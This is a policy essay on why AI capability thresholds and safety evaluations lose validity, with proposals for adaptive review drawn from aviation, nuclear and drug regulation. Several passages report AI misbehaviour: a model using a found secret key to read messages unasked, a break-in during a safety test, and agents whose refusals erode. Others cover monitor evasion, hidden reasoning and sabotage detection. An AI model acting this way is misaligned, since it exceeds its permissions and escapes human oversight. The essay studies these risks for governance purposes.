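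| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is a reasoning model and scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Anthropic created the index, so the exact gaps deserve some caution, but it is unsurprising that o3 was more capable than GPT-4o.

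Kaplan's second objection is that developers could change their loss figure by organising training or formatting the test differently. The third is that if companies agree to cap only pre-training, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. This is plausible, because training that rewards high scores can also reward cheating. A bad threshold may therefore both miss some dangerous models and encourage companies to build them.

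Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' figures are falling but not the figures themselves. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's software divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two companies' models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 1.2. If one company treats the word as a single token and the other splits it in two, the first reports a loss of 1.2 per token and the second reports 0.6. Companies could make their figures comparable by using the same test text and dividing by the number of characters, but they would have to keep that text out of everyone's training data.

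Pachocki proposed perplexity "and other measurements", so Kaplan's figures count against a limit based on loss alone, but not necessarily against the whole plan. They are still a problem for the plan. Perplexity accounts for training that needs less compute, but it is no better than compute at measuring what reasoning models gain after pre-training.

### What a robust threshold would need

To be robust, a single number would have to rise with a model's capability whatever the source of the improvement, be available early, and be hard to manipulate. None of the candidates so far meets all three conditions.

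| | Training compute | Perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is it known? | Before training | After pre-training, with forecasts earlier | After training |
| Does it reflect better algorithms? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it reflect reinforcement learning? | Only the amount of computing | No | Yes |
| Does it reflect longer reasoning? | No | No | Yes, if testers allow enough computing |
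| Can outsiders compare companies? | Yes, if they can verify reports | Not with private test data | Yes, with shared tests |

A capability index looks best in theory, and legislators have tried something similar. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a draft of SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The draft would have covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. That rule would still have worked if training came to need less compute. But the law would have depended on the benchmarks, and developers can't score a model until there is something to test, which is too late for precautions during training. Kaplan instead suggests tracking several quantities at once, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

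Hooker would have the threshold adjust automatically to cover a fixed top percentage of the models released each year. This deals with the growing number of models, but a percentile of compute would still miss an efficient model, so Hooker also recommends an index of several measures. Ord suggests keeping the threshold at 10^26 and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models that developers have trained to benefit from long reasoning. The lower threshold would cover the model with 70 billion weights in the example above if it had received such training. But adding it would make the rule more complicated and cause more argument about which models qualify.

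No single number seems likely to meet all the requirements, because the figures available before training measure what goes into a model, and those that measure its abilities come later. A compute threshold can still serve as one of several triggers for an assessment. It should then be low enough to include efficient models and impose light duties at first, and a model below it should still be assessed if its test results or use raise concerns.

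Even then, regulators need accurate figures. Ansari notes that the EU and American schemes both relied on compute figures reported by developers and had no independent technical way to check them. Companies normally keep these figures secret for competitive reasons. The public learned how little compute most of the 2026 Claude models had used only because Anthropic chose to disclose it anyway.

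## How a test can lose its validity without anyone noticing

A threshold only selects models for testing, and the tests themselves can lose their validity, sometimes obviously. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched the set in July 2025. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, a result OpenAI advertised in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Researchers call this saturation. A saturated test can no longer separate a good model from a better one, but anyone who looks at the scores can see the problem.

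A test loses its validity when its scores stop bearing on the danger people use them to judge, and this can happen while the scores still look normal. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from self-driving cars. A company may accurately count how often its cars hand control back to a human, but a falling count does not prove the cars are safer, because it would also fall if the company moved them to quieter roads. The link between the count and safety is an assumption that someone has to check separately.

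The two problems also tend to lead to opposite decisions. If a model gets nearly full marks on a test of dangerous biology, the developer has to treat it as dangerous or find better evidence. If the test has lost its validity, the model appears safe and the developer releases it.

### Why nobody reports the problem

People usually investigate a test when it gives a bad or absurd result. A test that has lost its validity gives a pass, which is what the developer hoped for. Assessment frameworks also tend to assign people to run the tests and respond to failures, but not to check whether the tests still suit the systems.

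Replacing a passed test costs money, and the developer might fail the new one. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that a client asked the testing company EquiStamp to build a harder hacking test. EquiStamp would have needed to buy details of unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Outside testers told Axios that they sometimes had days instead of weeks to study a model. They also depend on developers for access, and the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said "you have to stay on their good side". Testers in that position will probably run existing tests.

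Despite these incentives, some governments and developers have compared an old way of testing with a new one and published the difference. These comparisons are the best evidence of tests losing validity.

### Tests that stop too early

The clearest measurements concern elicitation. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests how well models can break into computers. To keep tests affordable, evaluators limit the tokens a model may use on each attempt. They had assumed that a higher limit would make little difference, and until recently they were right, because models lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes.

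AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this assumption began to fail in November 2025. AISI and a partner, Irregular, ran older and newer models on some of their private hacking tests with much higher token limits, up to 50 million in AISI's case. They also added software to help the models keep track of long sessions. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average attempt at the highest limit cost only about $10, though a full assessment needs many tasks and repeats.

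Later work by AISI, *More compute, more capability*, estimated the longest hacking task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model could complete 80% of the time. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the past year was also about 60% faster when measured at the higher limit. An evaluator who kept the old limit would have seen ordinary failures on the longer tasks, with no sign that the model had merely run out of tokens.

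The old limits are still adequate for some tests. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual limit.

### Systems that differ from the one tested

A test of one agent may reveal little about how a team of agents will behave. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents, set either in a consultancy that proposed business solutions or in a software team that built products. The teams were better at achieving business goals but worse at following ethical rules. Transcripts suggested that this happened because agents working on a small part of a job lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole, and because agents that behaved well failed to correct those that did not.

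A follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), suggests that testers cannot simply mark down every single-agent result by a fixed amount. Teams did worse than single agents on most of its safety tests, but the gap showed no clear trend as models became more capable, and a small gap on one task did not guarantee a small gap on another. Neither this experiment nor the earlier one shows that teams are more likely to cause a catastrophe, but both show that a good result for one agent does not carry over to a team. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing all the agents together in a controlled environment over many rounds of interaction, because some failures take time to develop.

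A single agent can also change after its test. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested a programming agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B model, first without a memory and then with strategies it had drawn from earlier tasks. With the strategies, its refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The strategies were only text that the model read before each task, so a check for changes to its weights would have found nothing.

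The earlier tasks do not have to be harmful. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents learned from harmless tasks in a simulated household while researchers repeated a safety test every 20 steps. Attacks soon succeeded more often, and no model returned to its original level of safety. In longer runs, safety was still declining after 800 steps.

Developers also keep improving models after outsiders have tested them. AISI assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its deployment and later received a newer version. The newer version completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The earlier version completed it in 3 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.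 With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference. But the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had done before.

### Danger before release

A test just before launch comes too late if the model does harm while it is still inside the company. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with bad aims could already do damage during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 happened during a safety test.

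Nobody seems to have measured how much of the risk arises before release, so the case depends on incidents and expert judgement. The closest thing to a measurement is a simulation in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in which Astra redid the final part of 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to AI agents. An automated monitor flagged 34 results as serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra found a secret key while investigating duplicate notifications and used it to read messages without asking. The rate of 0.06% is low, but a company that uses agents for much of its work may give them tens of thousands of tasks in a short time.

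OpenAI now requires Astra-class models to pass behavioural tests before staff can use them widely. This moves the tests earlier, but a model can still act during training and while being tested.

### Reasoning that testers cannot read

Testers can learn from a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, only if the model has to write down the steps that matter. AISI used mathematics competition problems to estimate the length of problem that a model could solve half the time if it had to answer at once, without writing anything down. The result was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors. OpenAI did, and found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when told to but apparently could not hide the long reasoning that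 complex tasks require.

New designs could take this further. An ordinary language model passes its input through all its layers, writes a token, then reads its text back in to continue. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) describes recurrent depth, a method Astra partly uses. Some layers feed their output back into themselves several times before the model writes anything, so part of the work leaves no text. Studies have found that such models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, which gives every developer a reason to adopt the method.

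Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI replied that the company had limited its use of the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. OpenAI is also fairly confident that the new design did not cause Astra's greater control over what it writes. Several experts Kahn interviewed were more worried that competitors would use the technique more heavily. A monitor would then report fewer suspicious thoughts simply because it had less to read.

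### When a model is able to do harm

All of this matters more once a model can do something dangerous and its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability. In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described how companies implicitly relied on low test scores to justify their releases. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

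About a year and a half later, OpenAI could no longer make the argument for hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra reached the company's Critical level because it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The argument still holds in other fields, since OpenAI judged Astra to be below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement.

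Once a developer can no longer argue that an AI is incapable of dangerous things, Chan told Transformer, the claim becomes that it cannot do them "given we're looking at it super hard". The developer then has to show that the model will refuse, that it is not disposed to cause harm, or that safeguards will stop it. Redwood develops control evaluations to test the safeguards. The testers assume that the model is trying to defeat them, devise the best attacks they can for it, and see whether any succeed.

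A pass is harder to interpret in this situation. It used to mean that the model could not do something dangerous even when testers tried to make it, but now it means that the model did not do it, or did not get away with it, in the situations testers thought to try.

### What a pass is worth

A small calculation shows how much a doubtful assumption can matter. The figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 systems are dangerous, and that a valid test passes 10% of dangerous systems and 95% of safe ones. Then 10 dangerous systems and 855 safe ones pass, and the chance that a system is dangerous despite passing is

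10 / (10 + 855) ≈ 1.2%

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the test is blind to a new kind of system, and passes dangerous ones as often as safe ones. The probability that a dangerous system passes is then

0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.355

On average, 35.5 dangerous systems pass along with the 855 safe ones, so the chance that a system that passes is dangerous is 35.5 / 890.5, or about 4%. If the test is certainly blind, 95 dangerous systems pass and the chance is 95 / 950, or 10%, the same as before the test.

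A 30% chance that the test is blind therefore more than triples the remaining risk, even though the test is probably valid. A valid test would pass 86.5% of all systems and a blind one 95%, so a single pass raises the probability of blindness only from 30% to 32%. Testers have to find out whether the test is blind another way, for instance by giving it a system they already know to be dangerous.

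### The TGN1412 drug trial

Medicine had a severe case of this in 2006. The company TeGenero had developed TGN1412, an antibody for leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It worked in a new way, by activating immune cells called T cells very strongly through the CD28 receptor. Studies in mice suggested that it would mainly produce the kind of T cell that calms the immune system, and monkeys showed no alarming reaction. TeGenero therefore chose a first human dose far below the level that appeared harmless in animals.

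On 13 March, researchers at a London hospital gave that dose to six healthy volunteers at about the same time. The volunteers began to fall ill within minutes, according to the review *TGN1412*. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* reports that all six were in intensive care within 16 hours with a life-threatening immune reaction. They all survived, some with permanent injuries.

The monkeys were the wrong animals to test. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* explains that the reaction came from a type of T cell that lacks CD28 in these monkeys, a difference from humans that nobody knew about in 2006. Without CD28, the monkeys' cells could not be activated by the antibody. Scientists took six years to work out what had happened, and *Living in LALA land?* argues that they had also underestimated the role of another part of the antibody. An expert group under Gordon Duff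 recommended changes that considerably affected later first trials in humans. For high-risk drugs, developers now work out the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people, rather than relying only on what animals can tolerate.

The analogy with AI holds for the central mistake. The animal results were accurate, and the rules for using them had worked for other drugs, but this drug worked by a new mechanism, and the assumption that monkeys would react as humans do no longer held. The monkeys had given a hint of the danger by releasing small amounts of the immune signals that later overwhelmed the volunteers, and the developers had done too few experiments on human cells.

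AI is a harder case in other respects. The volunteers' illness was obvious within minutes and had one likely cause, whereas a stolen password or a subtly sabotaged program might go unnoticed for months. Human T cells also stayed the same during the six years of research, while AI developers replace their models several times a year. Unlike an antibody, a model may detect when someone is testing it. Even this badly planned trial exposed only six people, while a popular AI model can reach millions within days.

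TGN1412 is famous partly because such disasters are rare. The case shows that a test that looks sound can miss a new mechanism, but not how often this happens with AI tests.

### Whether using several methods solves the problem

AI testers could reply that they already know about these problems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the validity of benchmarks can be hard to judge. Developers also combine benchmarks, red-teaming, outside assessments and monitoring, so a flaw in one method need not invalidate the whole assessment.

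This is a good reply if the methods can fail for different reasons, but they often share an assumption. A benchmark and a red-teaming exercise may both examine a single agent, and two outside testers may both use a version that the developer later replaces. In Astra's case, several of OpenAI's methods for finding deliberate underperformance or sabotage depend at least partly on the chain of thought. OpenAI found that monitors that look only at actions would catch many highly destructive acts but would have trouble telling deliberate underperformance from an honest mistake. The company concluded that it needs methods beyond reading the chain of thought, such as monitoring the model's internal signals.

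The table uses the earlier calculation to show what a second test adds. It gives the chance that a system is dangerous after passing one or two tests, each as accurate as before, if the tests' ordinary errors are unrelated.

| | One test | Two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests are certainly valid | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| Each has a separate 30% chance of being blind | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| A 30% chance that one false assumption blinds both | 4.0% | 3.3% |

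If both tests are certain to be valid, the second cuts the risk by about nine tenths. If they share a doubtful assumption, the second cuts the risk by less than a fifth, and adding more tests that share the assumption could never bring the risk below about 3.2%. A cruder second test that passed 30% of dangerous systems but did not depend on that assumption would reduce the risk to 1.3%.

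## Adaptive review: noticing a broken assumption and revising the rules

When several tests share an assumption, someone has to check that assumption, and someone needs the power to change the rules if it no longer holds.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can control it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised choosing policies that are cheap to correct when they turn out to be wrong, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem.

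In 2010 Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen described how an agency could put similar advice into practice, an approach they called planned adaptation. The regulator commits in advance to re-examine a rule and arranges to collect the evidence it will need for the review. They found few examples in American health, safety and environmental regulation. In one well-known case, the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common pollutants every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee.

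For AI, adaptive review means revising an assessment framework on a schedule, or when a stated trigger occurs, under powers set in advance. People have to notice that an assumption has failed, decide that the rules no longer fit, and change them. Any of these steps can delay the revision. With the EU's AI Act, changing the rules to address general-purpose models took far longer than noticing the gap.

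### A register of assumptions

A failed assumption is easier to notice if somebody has written it down. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their capability tests and justify them to outside experts. They listed three for tests of existing models: that testers have thought of every relevant way the system could cause harm, that a model that fails the test task would also fail the real one, and that testers have brought out the model's full ability. Forecasts about future models need seven more, one of which is that the tests track everything that makes models more capable, including new designs and better data as well as compute.

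Barnett and Thiergart thought developers might be able to justify many of these assumptions where the danger is a human misusing the model, since experts can think of most things a criminal would try. They saw no way to justify them for a system acting on its own, which might find a route no human had considered. They also wanted development of high-risk systems to stop unless the assumptions were very likely to hold. They believed nobody could yet justify several of them, so this rule would have halted a good deal of work in 2024. Listing the assumptions is still useful without such a strict penalty.

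METR has tried something similar on a small scale. While reviewing an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions that METR expected its judgement to depend on. METR could not publish the answers.

A register would pair each assumption with an observation that would refute it. Twin-engine airliners, for example, may fly far from the nearest airport only because engines rarely fail in flight. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* requires manufacturers to report every month on how often engines shut down across the world fleet. For aircraft approved to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport, manufacturers must issue whatever instructions airlines need to keep the rate at or below 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, or one shutdown in 50,000 hours. Because this limit was fixed in advance, nobody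 has to argue about whether engines are still reliable enough.

A register for the six assumptions common in AI assessment might look like this. The last column gives evidence that had appeared by late 2026.

| Assumption | Observation that would refute it | Contrary evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute is a guide to capability | A model below the threshold matches models above it on agreed tests | Claude models that advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP |
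| A model stays the same after testing | The original tests, repeated on the product in use, give clearly worse results | Experiments with agents that keep a memory |
| A single model is the thing to examine | A team of agents does something dangerous that its members do not do alone | Experiments, and the swarm that Amodei described |
| Public release is the moment of danger | A system harms outsiders during training or internal testing | The Hugging Face break-in |
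| Testers can bring out what a model can do | More computing time produces a result that testers had recorded as beyond the model | The AI Security Institute's hacking tests |
| Warning signs appear well before the danger | A model passes a warning level before anyone records it | Disputed at Anthropic |

A real register would need numbers, such as how much worse the repeated results must be. It would also need a named person to check each entry, someone not responsible for launching the product. Even then, it would cover only assumptions that somebody has recognised. A team that had never thought of agents working in groups would not have included the third row.

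### Incidents, near misses and expert alerts

Reports of problems can reveal an assumption that nobody had listed. American aircraft manufacturers must report thirteen kinds of failure, such as engine failures and fires caused by faulty equipment, to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 24 hours of establishing that one has occurred. They must also report any defect that could cause such a failure, even if it has not yet caused one. Near misses are worth reporting because they are much more common than disasters and reveal many of the same weaknesses.

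AI reporting laws are narrower. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of the listed incidents involve harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires that harm has occurred. A company whose agent broke out of a test environment but damaged nothing might therefore have no duty to report it, even though the escape would be strong evidence that its assumptions about containment were wrong.

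The AI Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that an unclassified model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then open an inquiry. This helps with dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold. But each alert concerns a particular model, so the procedure is poorly suited to warning that the tests no longer work. The panel would have to give that warning as ordinary advice, which does not start any procedure.

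### Evaluators inside the companies

Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer, and might learn of a new training method or way of using agents months before it appeared in a product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model. Apollo was taking steps to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

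Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. The six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive details.

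The arrangement soon exposed a disagreement, as it was meant to. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that the models it had on 15 July were below its early-warning threshold for automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. An early-warning threshold is of little use if the company and its reviewers cannot agree on whether models have crossed it. METR did not publish its view until 5 November, almost four months after the date in question.

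Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern, and METR could still list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

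OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will look at training and internal use as well as tests, and may publicly explain the limits of its work.

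Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them available only inside OpenAI, and read the models' raw chains of thought. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI refused, and can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI. But it may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Only unreleased models could test the assumption that danger begins at release, so the public will learn nothing from the pilot about whether that assumption is true.

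In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but agreed that the programme falls short of the promise.

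All of these arrangements are voluntary, and a company could end one when its findings became inconvenient. Access also does not guarantee good judgement. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Still, outsiders who work alongside a developer's researchers seem better placed than other outsiders to hear about a change in method before it affects a test score.

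### Novelty tests in aviation and nuclear law

Once someone notices a change, an official has to decide whether the existing rules can handle it. Two American industries have had legal tests for this decision for decades.

Aircraft designers must show that a new aircraft meets detailed safety standards, which were written with known designs in mind. When the FAA finds those standards inadequate or inappropriate because of a "novel or unusual design feature", it must write special conditions for that aircraft that provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the ordinary rules. The general standards can stay as they are while officials deal with the new feature. Under a separate provision, a manufacturer must apply for a new certificate if it changes an approved aircraft so extensively that the FAA would have to repeat substantially the whole investigation.

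Special conditions can fail if the analysis behind them is wrong. The FAA correctly recognised the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries as novel and wrote special conditions for them in 2007. In January 2013 batteries on two of the aircraft overheated, and one caught fire. American accident investigators later found that Boeing's analysis had assumed a short circuit in one cell would not spread to the others.

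Every American nuclear reactor has a safety analysis report that describes the accidents its designers considered, the equipment meant to prevent or contain them, and the methods used to calculate the results. The operator may change the plant without permission unless the change meets one of eight conditions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*. Four of the conditions apply only if the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood or severity of accidents and malfunctions that the report already covers. Another requires approval for any change that would create the possibility of "an accident of a different type" from any previously evaluated, however unlikely that accident seems.

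The rule dates from 1962. An older version, quoted in the Federal Register (1999), required operators to get approval if the probability of a known accident "may be increased" at all. Operators applied that version inconsistently, and in 1999 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replaced it with the present test of a "more than minimal" increase.

The operator decides whether a change meets any of the conditions, but must keep a written explanation and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. Changing the method of analysis can also require approval, unless the new results are essentially the same or more cautious. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* recounts that in 1997 the agency's staff concluded that operators had to judge a change by applying the same valid method to the plant before and after it, rather than by comparing an old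 result from one method with a new result from another.

In the same document, which follows an executive order of May 2025, the NRC proposes to relax the rule on methods. Computer models have improved greatly since 1999, but an operator that wants to use a better one may first need a licence amendment. The NRC would instead approve an operator's process for checking its models, and the operator could then adopt new models that passed the check. The condition about accidents of a different type would stay.

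### What an AI version could say

A novelty rule for AI could borrow from both industries. One possible wording is:

1. A developer must obtain the regulator's approval before it trains, uses internally or releases a system if a change in how people build or run that system would (a) create a possibility of serious harm of a different type from any that the last assessment considered, (b) make false an assumption listed in the register, or (c) replace a test method with one that the regulator has not approved, unless the new method is at least as likely to detect danger.
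2. The developer must record its reasons for deciding that a change needs no approval, and send the regulator a summary every three months.
3. If the existing tests are inadequate because of a novel or unusual feature, the regulator must set special conditions for that system, which must give at least as much assurance as the ordinary tests.

A developer would not need approval for a larger training run of a familiar kind, or for raising the token limit in a hacking test, since a higher limit can only reveal more of what the model can do. Lowering the limit to save money would need approval under (c). Moving much of a model's reasoning out of written text would need approval under (b) if the developer's safety case relied on reading that text. Connecting thousands of agents that had previously worked alone might need approval under both (a) and (b).

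Nuclear operators can tell whether an accident is of a different type by checking it against a list of known types. AI assessments have no list as thorough, and a vague one would let companies call almost anything familiar. Even a thorough list can become outdated. The NRC says its traditional list of accidents worked well for large water-cooled reactors but may have limited relevance to other designs. It has also had to add rules when experience revealed events outside the original list, such as a plant losing all its alternating-current power. The wording above also leaves the first decision to the developer, which might well never classify a change as novel. Embedded evaluators could check some of those decisions if they have the right to see them.

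### Powers to change the rules

The quickest way to revise the EU's compute threshold is a delegated act, which lets the Commission amend specified parts of a law without a new vote on the whole law. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission first consults experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. The delegated act can take effect sooner if both say they will not object.

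This power works when a shift makes the threshold wrong, but not when the shift calls for a different kind of rule. The Commission can lower 10^25 to 10^24 or add other indicators of capability, but it cannot use a delegated act to replace the duties of model providers with duties for people who run large groups of agents. That would take new legislation, and the original took more than three years.

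As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires the Commission to consider every year whether to amend the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses, and to report on the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. The yearly review does not cover the rules for general-purpose models, the part of the law that technical change has affected most.

California will review its definitions more often. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the terms that determine whom the law covers, including "frontier model" and its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, less than a month after Anthropic disclosed how many of its models fall below that threshold. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. The department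 can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to pass a bill to make them.

Regulators can also approve changes before they happen. American medical-device law normally requires a company to seek new clearance for a significant change, which is impractical for software that its maker retrains every few months. Since 2022 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit authority to accept a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will gather data, retrain and test the software each time, and assesses the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without asking again, but anything outside the plan normally needs a new application.

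Some AI developers already make a similar argument for their own models. Anthropic said that its 2025 sabotage risk report, which METR (2025) reviewed, applied to future models within a stated scope. A plan like this would work well for a model that keeps learning after release, because the developer could commit to repeating certain tests and withdrawing any update that failed. Its only protection against a change that nobody expected is that its limits show clearly when the company has gone beyond what the regulator approved.

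Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested a more basic revision in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Under their proposal, the law would apply to developers instead of models, and a measure such as yearly spending on AI research and development would determine which companies it covered. A company would remain covered even if it trained a more efficient model, built a team of agents or kept its best system for internal use. Three of the six assumptions would matter less: that compute indicates capability, that a single model is the thing to examine, and that release is the moment of danger.

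METR has already run a trial of this approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It studied how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally, with access to the most capable models each company had at the time. The assessment covered a fixed month, and METR intended to repeat it at intervals, whether or not any company was about to release a model.

Spending is also only a proxy for risk. A small firm could build a dangerous system cheaply by distilling a large firm's model, and a large firm might spend heavily on harmless products. Regulators would still have to work out how to test what companies build. But a company's size changes more slowly than its technology, so rules based on size should need revising less often.

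### How long revision takes

Suppose a regulator reviews its rules every 12 months and needs nine months to change one. If a shift is equally likely to happen at any time, it occurs on average six months before the next review, so the average lag is 6 + 9 = 15 months. An unlucky shift just after a review would go uncorrected for 21 months. In general, with T months between reviews and P months to change a rule,

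average lag = T/2 + P

| Arrangement | Average time to notice | Time to change the rule | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every four years | 24 months | 9 months | 33 months |
| Review every year | 6 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| Trigger with a fast procedure | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months |

At the rate Cotra and Denain calculated for 2026, OpenAI's pre-training loss would fall by about 0.04 in three months and 0.195 in fifteen months. The larger drop is most of the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and the first models that solved open mathematical problems.

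The formula assumes that a review always finds the problem. If each review had only an even chance of doing so, the regulator would need one more yearly review on average, and the lag would rise from 15 months to 27. Triggers also miss some shifts. If a trigger caught 70% of them and the yearly review caught the rest, the average lag would be 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 15 = 6.6 months. This is still less than half the lag with yearly reviews alone, so it makes sense to have both.

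A two-month procedure may be optimistic. The EU's period for objections alone is longer than that, and drafting and discussing the measure would take more time. California's legislature would need to pass a bill. A regulator that could set special conditions for one new system, as the FAA can, would not have to wait for the general rule to change. The EU could save time by preparing a delegated act in advance for foreseeable cases, such as a model below 10^25 FLOP that matches the leading ones.

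### The costs of frequent change

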